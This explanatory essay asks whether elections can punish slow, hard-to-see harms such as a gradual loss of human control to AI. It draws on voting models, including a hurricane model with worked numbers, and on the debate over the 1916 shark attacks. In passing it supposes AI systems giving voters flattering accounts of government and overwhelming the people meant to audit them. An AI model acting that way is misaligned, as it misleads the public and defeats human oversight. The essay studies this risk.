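# Can elections punish harms that voters cannot see? Electoral accountability and gradual loss of control to AI

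## How elections hold governments to account, and why slow harms are difficult

Electoral accountability is voters' power to reward or remove officeholders for what they did, and the effect of that prospect on what officeholders do. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012) treats it as one case of a common relation, in which A is accountable to B if A has an understood duty to act on B's behalf and B can reward or punish A for how A does so. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, and chief executives to their boards. Elections are unusual because officeholders are accountable to millions of people, most of whom spend little time watching them.

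Elections hold a government to account best when it does something that people feel and dislike. It is much less clear that they work against a harm that builds up over decades and hurts nobody visibly, such as people slowly losing influence over government to artificial intelligence.

### Judging a government by results

Most citizens know little about policy. The usual argument that they can still control their governments is that they vote retrospectively, judging the incumbent on how things went rather than on promises. V. O. Key, an American political scientist, described the electorate in 1966 as "an appraiser of past events, past performance, and past actions". Morris Fiorina asked even less of voters in 1981, arguing that they need not know what the government's economic or foreign policy is, only whether their own lives have got better or worse. On his account, they can tell that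 something is wrong if jobs have gone, sons have died in a foreign war or polluters have fouled the water. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, had already given a reason to judge incumbents on their record, which is fact, rather than on promises, which are conjecture.

Many people do seem to vote this way. Achen and Bartels review the evidence in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), including Gerald Kramer's 1971 study of 34 American congressional elections. Kramer found that economic ups and downs, above all the change in real income during the election year, accounted for about half the variation in the vote.

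Achen and Bartels nevertheless doubt that the method works as well as Fiorina hoped. A recession may not be the president's fault. Worse, people may misjudge their own welfare. They can directly sense few of the gravest environmental threats, and when staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared public and expert views of such threats, they found little correlation. The agency's analysts noted in 1987 that the public's mistakes seemed to be skewing the agency's priorities, because it was responding to public concern.

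Hart and Matthews (2023) reach a more favorable conclusion about voters in *Quality Control*. In eleven experiments, their respondents made reasonable use of information about performance, often by comparing it with a benchmark, although they gave too much weight to the most recent part of the record. But the experiments gave respondents this information, so the results are much better evidence of how voters judge what they see than of whether they would have seen it otherwise.

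One could also expect less of elections. Malcolm (2023), in *The Purpose and Limits of Electoral Accountability*, accepts that voters either do not know how well their rulers performed or do not vote on what they know, but argues that elections are still valuable because they can stop rulers from committing or allowing substantial harms. Preventing such harms is a more realistic job for voters than grading a government on every issue. It remains unclear whether elections can do this when a harm becomes substantial without becoming conspicuous.

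### Sanctioning and selection

Elections have two functions. Sanctioning deters bad conduct by threatening removal, and selection picks better officeholders for the future.

In a pure sanctioning model, all politicians are equally able, but an incumbent may put graft or a pet ideological project ahead of the voters' welfare. Voters see only the results of her work, which depend on both effort and luck, so they set a standard for results and vote out any incumbent who falls short. If the standard is too high, an incumbent expects to lose whatever she does and has no reason to try. In Achen and Bartels's version of the model, the best standard gives the incumbent exactly an even chance of re-election.

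In a selection model, voters treat the same results as evidence of the incumbent's ability. In *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017), the voter sees the results, revises his estimate of the chance that the incumbent is able, and keeps her if that chance is higher than the challenger's. He does not vote to punish. The winner faces no further election and will make the least effort possible, so he can gain only by choosing the abler person. The vote still disciplines the incumbent, because she works harder beforehand to make her results look like those of an able politician.

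These two functions can conflict. In one of Ashworth and colleagues' examples, an incumbent has to supervise the civil service. If she is on good terms with the officials, she gets decent work from them without watching them closely. If she is on bad terms, she must watch them closely, and every extra hour makes a large difference. When electoral pressure pushes both kinds of politician to supervise more, their results therefore become more alike. Voters get better government now but learn less about the person they are re-electing. Ashworth and colleagues do not discuss AI, but good AI advice might make it harder to tell able politicians from weak ones in much the same way.

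Slow harms weaken both functions. Voters cannot select politicians on results that have not yet appeared, and the threat of removal means little to a politician who will have retired before they do. Fiorina's account offers a partial answer because it relies on politicians anticipating how the public will react. A minister who expects voters to find out next year has reason to behave well today, even if nobody has noticed anything yet, provided she expects to still want their votes then.

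### What an informed vote is worth

Voters could notice more if they studied more. Downs explained why most of them do not. Information about politics costs time, and it repays a selfish voter only if it leads to a better vote and that vote decides the election. Its value is roughly

p × q × B

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, q is the chance that the voter's reading turns a wrong choice into a right one, and B is what the better government is worth to that voter.

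There is a good estimate of p, the chance that one vote decides the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls and forecasts from the week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter, such as New Mexico and Virginia. Suppose, generously, that electing the better president is worth $10,000 to a voter, and that an evening's reading has a one in ten chance of correcting a mistaken choice. The evening is then worth one six-hundredth of a cent on average, and a hundredth of a cent in New Mexico. Almost any other use of the evening is worth more. Staying uninformed about politics for this reason is called rational ignorance.

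Downs allowed that some people do have reason to seek out political information, because they enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to persuade others or lobby. Everyone also picks up what he called "free" information from colleagues, the car radio, or a newspaper at the barber's. Most voters get nearly all their political information this way, so they are unlikely to learn a fact that never reaches them through such sources.

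The calculation is different for a voter who cares about other people. A short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Andrew Gelman in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), shows that in a single-level election with a real contest, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. The total benefit of a better government grows with the number of citizens, so the two effects roughly cancel. If the better president is worth only $100 to each of 300 million Americans, the total is $30 billion, and with the 2008 average odds the same evening of reading is worth $50. Ignorance is therefore rational for selfish voters but not for everyone. Public-spirited voters still have to choose what to read about, though, and will probably choose a problem that has already appeared in the free stream.

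A diffuse harm affects many people slightly, so none of them has much reason to act on it, while a concentrated interest is a small group with enough at stake to organize and spend money. Downs concluded that a vote-seeking government will rationally give such groups more weight than their share of the electorate, because they are more likely to base their votes on that one issue and can pay to persuade others.

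### Gradual loss of control

Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over human roles, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives rulers a motive to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work, people are needed less, much as governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers. Human welfare then depends more on deliberate steering, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken too.

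In this account, democratic processes, including elections, "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Any human review of the systems' reasoning might also rely on AI. Eventually, people would still vote, but citizens and even politicians would have lost control of the important decisions. Competition between firms and between states is enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots it, because those that keep humans in charge work more slowly and fall behind.

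Gradual loss of control to AI is hard for retrospective voters to punish because conditions might improve while it happens. Kulveit and colleagues imagine lower crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient public services. A citizen who followed Fiorina's advice and checked for changes in her own welfare might find nothing to complain about.

Nobody has observed the outcome this scenario describes, but some researchers think that early forms of the problem are already here. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways in which AI can damage democratic institutions and argues that all seven are visible to varying degrees. In one of them, AI systems are so opaque and make so many decisions that they overwhelm the people who are supposed to audit them. Such problems make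 the scenario easier to take seriously, but a government that struggles to audit its AI systems is still far from one that humans no longer direct.

### The steps from a harm to a lost election

An election can punish a harm only if the harm occurs, voters notice it, they trace it to a policy, they hold an officeholder responsible for that policy, the harm influences their vote, and the ballot offers an alternative. Political scientists often use a shorter list. Moffett's *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting*, for example, lists observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation. The longer list separates blaming a policy from blaming a person, which matters when AI is involved. Two invented examples show how differently these steps can go.

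| Step | A government closes a local hospital | Officials come to follow AI advice they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | The nearest emergency room is now an hour away | Officials sign decisions whose reasons they could not defend or dispute |
| Voters notice | Patients and staff know at once | Offices stay open and letters arrive faster than before |
| They trace it to a policy | The ministry published a closure order | Each office adopted its own software, for its own reasons |
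| They pin it on an officeholder | The health minister signed the order | Many officials under several governments each gave up a little judgment |
| It weighs in their vote | Some families will vote on nothing else | It competes with prices, jobs and the hospital |
| The ballot offers an alternative | The opposition promises to reopen it | The opposition plans to use the same systems |

Voters can tell when the hospital closed and who approved the closure. The government may still be re-elected, because most voters live near another hospital.

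In the AI advice case, the chain breaks at the second step, and repairing that step would not be enough. Suppose a newspaper proved that officials in one ministry could no longer explain their own decisions. Readers would still have to find the policy responsible and someone to blame, and the minister could truthfully say that the practice began under her predecessor. Also, while the minister who closed the hospital knows that she did so and could have kept it open, an official who cannot check the AI's advice may not know that anything is wrong, and the threat of electoral defeat will not enable her to find out. That threat can still influence the earlier choice of whether to rely on such advice at all, provided that voters care about that choice when it comes up.

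Local trade unions offer a test of how strong accountability is when every step is easy, because members know who negotiates for them and have an obvious stake in the result. The Covid-19 recession devastated some industries and barely touched others, so Moffett compared union elections in the two groups. Exposure to this severe and visible shock cut the odds that a union executive stayed in office by only about 16 percent. Moffett considers this surprisingly little for such a disaster, though members may have been fair to their leaders, since no union president caused the pandemic.

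### Three ways to miss a harm

Accountability for slow harms fails most obviously when voters don't notice the harm, which can happen for three reasons. First, the harm may be slow. If hospital waiting times grow by a few days each year, no single year looks bad, and voters who judge mainly by recent months compare this year with last year when they should compare it with twenty years ago. Second, the harm may be spread thin. A needless two-dollar charge on every prescription can cost a country a fortune without giving any one patient a reason to look into it. Third, the information may be filtered before it reaches voters. A hospital's death rate may rise sharply without voters learning of it, because the ministry does not publish the figure or no reporter covers the hospital any more.

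Voters need records that go back far enough to reveal a slow harm, and someone whose job is to add up the small losses from a thinly spread one. Neither remedy helps much with filtering, because the records and totals may exist without voters ever seeing them. Gradual loss of control could involve all three problems. Government offices would hand over judgment to AI systems one task at a time, each citizen would lose only a minute share of influence, and people might rely on AI systems to learn what their government does.

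No election has yet been decided by a gradual loss of control to AI, so the evidence has to come from older harms, such as floods, hunger and wrongly stopped benefits. In these cases, one or two of the steps to accountability were hard, and researchers could see how voters responded. The analogies are imperfect, mostly because the older cases were easier for voters. Human officials still made the important choices, or at least could reverse them, and a later government could change course, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that is effectively irreversible. If voters failed to trace a harm under the easier conditions, there is strong reason to doubt that they could do so with AI. Cases where they succeeded are weaker evidence that they could do it again, and depend on whether what helped them, such as a vivid event or a trusted newspaper, would also be present with AI.

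## What voters must observe to judge a government: the hurricane model

Voters can judge a government by its results only if a good government and a bad one would have produced noticeably different results, and often they would not. If no hurricane hits for four years, the streets stay dry whether or not the governor maintained the levees.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) starts with an example about hurricanes. Politicians are either good or bad at preparing for hurricanes, and nobody can see how well prepared a place is until one strikes. Voters think the incumbent is more likely to be good than a challenger, so they re-elect her if no hurricane comes, because they have learned nothing new. If one comes, they infer from the damage how well she prepared and re-elect her only if she prepared well.

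Suppose that 70 out of every 100 incumbent governors are good. In calm places all 100 win re-election, including the 30 bad ones. In places hit by a hurricane only the 70 good ones win, because voters there have learned something about their governor that voters in calm places could not. A researcher comparing the two would be right to conclude that hurricanes make incumbents more likely to lose, but wrong to infer that voters foolishly blame politicians for the weather. The same problem makes it harder to interpret evidence on how voters react to other random events, such as shark attacks.

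### How a voter learns from a result

In real life a storm reveals less than everything, and calm weather may reveal a little. The full model allows for this. In its simplest form, what the voter experiences during a term is

result = quality − storm + luck

where quality is high for a good incumbent and low for a bad one. The voter can see the result and the strength of the storm, but not quality or luck. He adds the storm back in, which leaves quality plus luck, and asks which kind of incumbent was more likely to produce that. If c is his confidence beforehand that the incumbent is good, and g and b are the likelihoods of this result under a good and a bad incumbent, Bayes' rule gives his new confidence as

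c × g / (c × g + (1 − c) × b)

The voter re-elects the incumbent if, after seeing the result, he thinks she is at least as likely to be good as the challenger. Suppose he starts out two-thirds confident that the incumbent is good and gives the challenger an even chance of being good. He will switch only after a result that is more than twice as likely under a bad incumbent as under a good one.

In this version, storms don't affect the incumbent's chances of reelection, because when a storm lowers results by one unit, the voter lowers his standard by exactly one unit. The economist Justin Wolfers had used this kind of model to argue that rational voters should ignore events unrelated to a governor's competence.

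Ashworth and colleagues show that the conclusion depends on a convenient piece of arithmetic. Subtracting the storm from quality means that a good governor is better than a bad one by the same amount in every kind of weather. They replace the formula with

result = (quality − storm)ᵏ + luck

The exponent k determines whether a storm widens or narrows the gap between good and bad governments. If a good incumbent has a quality of 1.5 and a bad one has a quality of 1, then with k = 1 the gap is 0.5 both in calm weather and in a storm of strength 1. With k = 1/2, the storm widens the gap from 0.22 to 0.71, so the voter learns more, as when a hurricane tests the levees. With k = 3/2, the storm narrows it from 0.84 to 0.35, and the voter learns less. This could happen if good governors are better at attracting investment, but a disaster stops all investment whoever is in charge. k must be exactly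 1 for storms to have no effect on what voters learn, and there is no political reason to expect that value.

When storms widen the gap, they affect the voter's standard in two opposite ways. He forgives the incumbent for damage that any governor would have suffered, which lowers the standard. He also takes bad results more seriously because luck explains less of them, which raises the standard if he favored the incumbent to begin with. The second effect can be larger. If k is one-half and luck has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest result the two-thirds confident voter will accept rises from −1.97 in calm weather to −0.63 in the storm. Incumbents win 99.9 percent of the time in calm weather and about 85 percent of the time in the storm.

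The same storm can help an incumbent who enters the election behind. If the voter thinks there is only a one-third chance that she is good, she almost never wins in calm weather but wins about 15 percent of the time after a storm, because the storm gives her an opportunity to prove him wrong.

### A harm with no hurricane

Ashworth and colleagues write about disasters and other shocks. This section extends their model to a harm that never produces a revealing shock, and the numbers below are part of that extension.

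The signal in a result is the gap between what good and bad governments deliver on average, and the noise is luck. The gap, d, is measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the voter thinks the incumbent and the challenger are equally likely to be good, he removes the incumbent whenever the result falls below the midpoint between the two averages. A bad incumbent then loses with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For the two-thirds confident voter, the probability is Φ(d/2 − ln 2/d). The same method gives the probability that he removes a good incumbent by mistake.

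| Gap between good and bad governments | Voter's starting view of the incumbent | Bad incumbents removed | Good incumbents removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (d = 2) | Same as the challenger | 84% | 16% |
| Large (d = 2) | Two-thirds confident | 74% | 9% |
| Small (d = 0.2) | Same as the challenger | 54% | 46% |
| Small (d = 0.2) | Two-thirds confident | 0.04% | 0.02% |

A large gap between the results expected under good and bad governments resembles a hurricane that tests the levees, and a small gap resembles a slow harm that barely shows in any single term. When the gap is small, a voter who has no favorite does little better than chance. A voter who mildly prefers the incumbent keeps her almost regardless of what happens, since only a result about three and a half standard deviations below the midpoint between the two expected results would change his mind. His choice is reasonable,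 because the results are such weak evidence about her that his earlier opinion is the best guide he has.

Repeated observation helps, but slowly. Averaging n independent results shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so a voter without a favorite removes a bad incumbent with probability Φ(d√n/2). With d = 0.2, getting back to 84 percent requires 100 results, or 400 years at one result per four-year term. Monthly figures would take a little over eight years if each month's luck were independent of the last, but a bad winter or a recession usually affects several months in a row. Measuring a hundred towns at the same time might work better, provided that most of the luck is local. No resident can see a hundred towns, so somebody would have to collect the figures and add them up.

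Inspectors could also check the levees before the storm, which would help voters tell good governments from bad ones without a flood. Similarly, a ministry whose officials rely on AI advice could work for a week without its AI systems as an exercise. An unplanned outage would provide the same information but cause more harm. Either would show citizens whether the staff can still decide claims on their own, but not who actually makes the decisions in an ordinary week, when the systems are running.

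The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is worse than a small gap, because public services may improve as officials hand over their judgment to AI. Suppose that governments that depend heavily on AI deliver services one standard deviation better, on average, than governments that keep people in charge. A voter who has no initial preference and judges by service quality would then remove 69 percent of the governments that keep people in charge and 31 percent of those that depend on AI. More data of the same kind would make the voter even more likely to choose the AI-dependent government. To correct the error, the voter would have to treat quick and accurate service as a bad sign, which would be hard for someone who benefits from it.

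### Can voters threaten instead?

So far the voter has used elections to select good politicians. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how well the voter can control an incumbent by sanctioning alone. In this version of the pure sanctioning model, the incumbent privately sees how favorable conditions are before she decides how hard to work. Her performance is her effort multiplied by the conditions. The voter sees only this performance and re-elects her if it meets his standard.

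Suppose conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and another term is worth 0.8 units of effort to the incumbent. If the voter sets a standard of 0.4 and conditions are 0.8, she can meet it with an effort of 0.5, so she does. If conditions are only 0.4, she would need an effort of 1, which is more than another term is worth to her, so she does nothing and accepts defeat. She meets this standard half the time, and the voter gets 0.2 on average. If he raises the standard to 0.7, she usually gives up, and his average falls below 0.09. He gets the same average if he lowers the standard to 0.1, because she nearly always meets it but with little effort.

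Ferejohn concluded that the voter should keep the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in the proof. A promise of leniency in later terms makes re-election more valuable, so the incumbent works harder now. In the simplest version, where conditions are uniformly distributed and defeated politicians cannot return to office, the best standard starts high and loosens over time, and the chance of re-election rises from 50 percent toward about 68 percent. Even with this correction, the incumbent has no reason to work to prevent harms that do not affect the performance the voter sees.

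Ferejohn also found that when voters differ, they can lose all control over the incumbent. If each voter looks only at his own share of what the government provides, the incumbent, who needs just over half of them, satisfies those who ask for least. Anyone left out would have done better to ask for slightly less, so voters undercut each other until the incumbent has to give them nothing. They can avoid this by all judging her on how the whole country is doing. This result is a problem for Fiorina's advice that voters need only check their own lives, particularly when the harm is diffuse.

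Voters also might not carry out their threat to remove a government that performs badly. In Ferejohn's model they lose nothing by doing so, because the challenger is exactly as good as the incumbent. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) describes Fearon's result for politicians who differ. If past results carry even a tiny amount of information about the future, a rational voter chooses the candidate she expects to perform better rather than voting to punish past performance.

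Suppose a mayor skips a year of bridge inspections but still seems more competent than her opponent. At the start of the year, voters would have liked to threaten to vote her out if she skipped them. By election day, voting her out can't undo the missed inspections and would only replace her with someone who seems worse. If she expects this, the threat gives her little reason to inspect the bridges.

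*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) offers a more hopeful result about the long run. It studies an endless series of elections in which good politicians always work hard and opportunists do so only to keep their jobs. If opportunists cannot be made to work hard all the time, perhaps because voters observe performance too poorly, voters eventually remove every opportunist who takes office and at some point find a good politician whom they keep forever. If opportunists can be made to work hard all the time, a worse long-run pattern is also possible. Voters sometimes remove an incumbent with an above-average reputation because they expect an opportunist in that position to coast, and opportunists keep taking office and shirking from time to time.

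Both outcomes depend on the assumption that a government's effort changes what voters see. In the long run, even a faint signal is enough, as long as there is one. The long run may be very long, as the hundred results needed above suggest, and Kartik and colleagues do not estimate how long it is. An electorate that takes a century to find a good government has still done well if the harm was repairable, like potholes, but not if it was a loss of control that became irreversible after fifty years.

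### Why better information can leave voters worse off

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that giving voters more information about what their governments do can backfire, because politicians change their behavior when they know that voters are watching more closely.

In the hurricane model, the voter's favorite policy is 0, and a moderate politician always chooses it. An extremist incumbent prefers a policy θ to the right of 0, and an extremist challenger prefers −θ, equally far to the left. Politicians serve two terms, with an election between them. In each term, the voter's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and 0, plus a random amount. The winner of the election never faces voters again, so an extremist who wins chooses her preferred policy.

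If the voter can see the policy itself, any policy other than 0 reveals that the politician is an extremist and loses her the election. She therefore has no reason to compromise, and either chooses 0, as a moderate would, or chooses the policy she wants and leaves office. She chooses 0 only if she cares enough about the second term, meaning that the weight she puts on it, δ, is at least 1/(5 − 3p), where p is the chance that a politician is moderate.

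Now suppose the voter sees only his own welfare, which depends on luck as well as policy. A slightly more moderate policy then gives the extremist a slightly better chance of re-election, so she compromises. When the future counts for little, the voter gets a better policy today than he would if he could see everything, but he becomes worse at spotting extremists.

The gain can exceed the loss, for example when θ = 0.8, p = ½, δ = 0.2 and luck has a standard deviation of 1. The table includes a voter who notices neither policy nor welfare. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita do not consider this case, but it follows easily from their setup.

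| What the voter observes | Policy an extremist incumbent chooses | Chance that she is re-elected | Voter's expected loss over both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy and his own welfare | 0.80 | 0% | 0.29 |
| Only his own welfare | 0.69 | 41% | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 100% | 0.32 |

The voter who sees only his welfare does best, even though he re-elects two extremists in five and removes just as large a share of the moderates. The extremist's small compromise makes up for these mistakes, because the first term counts for four times as much as the second. The voter who notices nothing does worst. He gets no compromise beforehand and learns nothing with which to choose afterwards. (He is indifferent between the candidates, and the model gives ties to the incumbent.)

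With a larger δ, an extremist whom the voter can watch will imitate a moderate completely. The voter then gets a perfect policy before the election but cannot tell whether he is re-electing a moderate or an extremist. For some parameter values, this also leaves him worse off than if he had seen only his welfare.

A second version of the model, about effort, gives a stronger result. If effort matters at least as much for able politicians as for weak ones, the voter is always better off not seeing how hard the incumbent worked. In the simplest case, the outcome is the sum of ability and effort. A voter who sees the incumbent's effort subtracts it before judging her ability, so working harder doesn't make her look abler. It does when the voter can't see her effort, which gives her a reason to work harder.

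Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that nobody can tell how well a democracy works from facts about voters alone. They do not recommend keeping voters ignorant. For slow harms, the last row of the table matters more. Ignorance of policy helped the voter only because he could still feel the policy's effects. When he cannot feel them, as with a gradual loss of influence, telling him about the policy reduces his loss from 0.32 to 0.29.

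### What the models leave out

Real voters know much less than the ones in these models. The voter in the hurricane model knows how strong the storm was, how much damage a good governor would have allowed, and how common good governors are. A real voter judging a slow harm may know none of this. For instance, if he cannot tell how much pressure a government was under to adopt AI systems, he cannot account for that pressure, and it adds more noise to his judgment.

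The voter in the hurricane model also judges the government on a single matter, while real voters must judge everything it does, which weakens even a clear signal. Suppose a voter adds up his satisfaction on 25 equally noisy issues, and good and bad governments differ on only one of them, by the large gap of 2. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that he removes a bad incumbent drops from 84 to 58 percent. The model also leaves out what governments do after the disaster, such as handing out relief, which may change what voters learn.

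The model also leaves out parties, which could help or hurt. A party outlives its ministers' careers, so it has a reason to stop them from causing harms that will appear after they retire. Ferejohn suggested treating the candidates in his model as parties for much this reason. But parties also have loyal supporters. Even with the large gap, a voter who starts 90 percent confident that his party's incumbent is good, and gives the challenger an even chance of being good, will remove a bad incumbent only 46 percent of the time.

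For AI, the hurricane model's most important omission is harm that weakens the voter's own ability to observe. The model comes closest to this when k is greater than 1. When k is 1.5 and the voter is two-thirds confident, the chance of removing a bad incumbent falls from 34 percent in calm weather to 4 percent in the storm, so the incumbent is safest when the damage is greatest. Even then, the voter can see the storm and knows to trust the results less. If the harm includes worse reporting, or AI systems that give voters a flattering account of what their government does, he may keep trusting the results as much as before.

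## The 1916 shark attacks: do voters punish governments for bad luck?

The voter in the hurricane model can separate a governor's mistakes from the weather. Achen and Bartels doubt that real voters do this. They argue that people punish incumbents for bad times whether or not the incumbents were responsible, and they call this blind retrospection. Their most famous evidence is the 1916 presidential election, which followed a series of shark attacks.

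### Twelve days in July

In July 1916, sharks killed four people within twelve days in New Jersey. Two died at the beach resorts of Beach Haven and Spring Lake, and two in a river at Matawan, which has no beach. The deaths were a shock because most scientists believed sharks did not attack people unprovoked. Less than a year earlier, a New York Times editorial had dismissed the idea that local sharks were dangerous, according to National Geographic's *2 weeks, 4 deaths, and the start of America's fear of sharks* (2015).

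Thousands of people had gone to the shore that summer, during a heat wave and a polio epidemic, according to the Florida Museum of Natural History. Achen and Bartels (2018) report in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that by the second week of July, hotels and guest houses along much of the shore were three-quarters empty on some of the best beach days of the year. The town of Wildwood offered $1,000 for killing a man-eating shark, and a congressman proposed giving the federal Bureau of Fisheries $5,000 to help exterminate sharks. President Woodrow Wilson, a former governor of New Jersey, was running for re-election that November, and some people explicitly blamed him for not solving the problem.

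Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016) describes how Achen came across the case by chance in the early 2000s, when he saw two books about the attacks on the front table of a bookstore. The case seemed to offer a clean test of whether voters punish governments for bad luck, since no president can control sharks.

Achen and Bartels compared the vote in the four counties that depended on beach tourism (Monmouth, Ocean, Atlantic and Cape May) with the vote in the rest of New Jersey. Some counties leaned more Democratic than others, so the researchers adjusted for Wilson's vote share in 1912, when he first ran for president. They also adjusted for a group of urban counties influenced by party machines, organizations that traded jobs and favors for votes, because the machines had turned against Wilson by 1916. They left out Essex County, where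 the Democratic boss had already fought him in 1912. Wilson's vote share in the beach counties was 3.2 percentage points lower than these adjustments would predict.

They then looked at Ocean County, where the beach towns lie on two thin strips of land, at most a few miles from similar towns on the mainland. The two groups had voted alike in 1912. In 1916, Wilson's vote share in the beach towns fell by about 10 points.

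Wilson lost New Jersey by almost 12 points but won the presidency without it, so the shark attacks did not decide the election. Achen and Bartels cared about the case because of how voters seemed to have reasoned. If people punish a president for shark attacks, they probably also punish governments for recessions that began abroad. When voters mistake luck for skill, elections become worse both at picking good politicians and at disciplining bad ones.

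### Do shark attacks usually cost votes?

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, challenged the finding in four ways. They first collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, along with county results for every presidential election in that period, and checked whether the president's party did worse than usual in a county after an attack there. It lost half a percentage point on average, which was too little to distinguish from chance. When they counted only attacks in election years, it gained 0.2 points. None of their ten versions of the test, including some that treated every coastal county in the state as affected, gave an effect as large as one point in either direction.

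Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general reduce the president's vote. They argued that the 1916 attacks had ruined a tourist season, caused a national sensation and led people to blame the president, and they suspected that few of the other 96 had done anything similar. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the exchange in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019) and quoted Fowler and Hall's response that both sides now agreed that voters do not blame incumbents for about 99 percent of recorded shark attacks.

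The reply is fair, but it makes the theory much narrower. Voters who react only when they lose money and hear someone blame the president are not punishing him for every misfortune, and they may have a reasonable complaint if they think he responded badly. The reply also means that the claim about sharks depends on one election in one state, so the details of that election matter a lot.

### Machines, beaches and a town with 90 voters

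Fowler and Hall's second and third challenges were that the New Jersey result depended on debatable choices about which places to compare. The table shows the results when they changed some of these choices. "Significant" means that, by the standard calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

| Comparison | Estimated change in Wilson's vote, in points | Significant? |
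|---|---|---|
| Four beach counties and the rest of the state, as in Achen and Bartels | −3.2 | Yes |
| Only the two counties where attacks happened count as affected | −2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties count as affected | −2.1 | No |
| No adjustment for party machines | −2.3 | No |
| A list of machine counties based on the 1960s | −2.1 | No |
| Beach and nearby towns in Ocean County, leaving out Seaside Park | −12.8 | Yes |
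| The same towns, including Seaside Park | −5.6 | No |
| Ocean County, allowing for changes in town boundaries | −2.9 to −4.2 | No |
| Beach and nearby towns in all four beach counties | +0.4 | No |

Fowler and Hall also ran the county-level analysis with all 396 combinations of the choices they considered defensible. The estimated loss was smaller than 3.2 points in 91 percent of them and not statistically significant in 74 percent.

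Achen and Bartels answered that most of these alternatives got the history wrong. Counting every coastal county as a beach county includes Hudson County, whose waterfront was docks and warehouses. Classifying counties by the party machines of the 1960s is also a mistake, because the machines of 1916 were different. When Achen and Bartels replaced their own list of machine counties with other measures, such as the share of immigrants or a historian's list of urban counties, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points and was usually statistically significant. Their argument is stronger, because even the county estimates they reject show Wilson losing at least two points, and the choices that weaken the result most are hard to defend historically.

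Fowler and Hall also argued that the beach counties had voted unusually in 1912, the baseline for the comparison, not in 1916. Three major candidates ran in 1912, and Theodore Roosevelt split the Republican vote. Achen and Bartels found that 1912 no longer stood out once they gave larger counties more weight.

The argument about towns was largely about whether to include Seaside Park, which had 90 voters in 1916. Achen and Bartels had left it out because they thought it had split in two after 1912. Fowler and Hall found that its legal boundaries had never changed, and that the new town next door, Seaside Heights, came from land in two other townships. When they put Seaside Park back in, the estimated loss fell by more than half.

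Achen and Bartels then used local newspapers, railroad routes and handwritten election returns to find out where the residents of Seaside Heights had voted before it became a town. Their legal polling place was in Bayville, more than 11 miles away by two trains, and no road bridge crossed the bay until 1914. They already collected their mail and sent their children to school in Seaside Park, so they had almost certainly voted there too. When Seaside Heights held its first elections in 1913, the number of votes cast in Seaside Park dropped. Seaside Park's totals before and after 1913 therefore covered different groups of people, which was a good reason to leave Seaside Park out.

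This defends the result for Ocean County, but not the wider claim. Across 67 towns in all four beach counties, Fowler and Hall found no sign that beach towns had turned against Wilson more than their neighbors had. Achen and Bartels questioned how Fowler and Hall had matched the towns but did not offer a comparison of their own. Wilson also gained votes in both Matawan municipalities, where two of the four victims died. Matawan had no beach, so this is not surprising if voters were reacting to lost tourist income, but it gives little support to the idea that they were reacting to the deaths themselves.

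*Beaches or Boarding?* (*American Politics Research*, February 2026) revisits the attacks, tourism and the 1916 vote. It notes that recent studies have reached contrasting conclusions about whether voters punish officials for irrelevant events.

### How often coastal counties swing without sharks

The most damaging objection, which does not depend on New Jersey's history, is that the standard calculation treats each county as a separate piece of evidence. Votes in neighboring beach counties may shift together because the counties share a local industry, a popular candidate or something else. If so, four counties provide little more evidence than one.

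Fowler and Hall checked how much this matters with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. They took 593 state results from presidential elections with no fatal shark attack in that election cycle or the one before, and compared coastal with inland counties. In 32 percent of these results, the two groups differed by at least as much as in New Jersey in 1916. In 27 percent the difference was statistically significant, when only 5 percent should have been. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as New Jersey's if sharks had no effect. Achen and Bartels had reported a p-value of about 0.01, but Fowler and Hall put it at about 0.32.

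Achen and Bartels replied that everyone knows coasts sometimes vote differently, and that Fowler and Hall had not named anything other than the shark attacks that could have shifted the Jersey Shore's vote in 1916. They also pointed out that a significant fall in the vote, as opposed to a rise, would occur by chance only about one time in seven.

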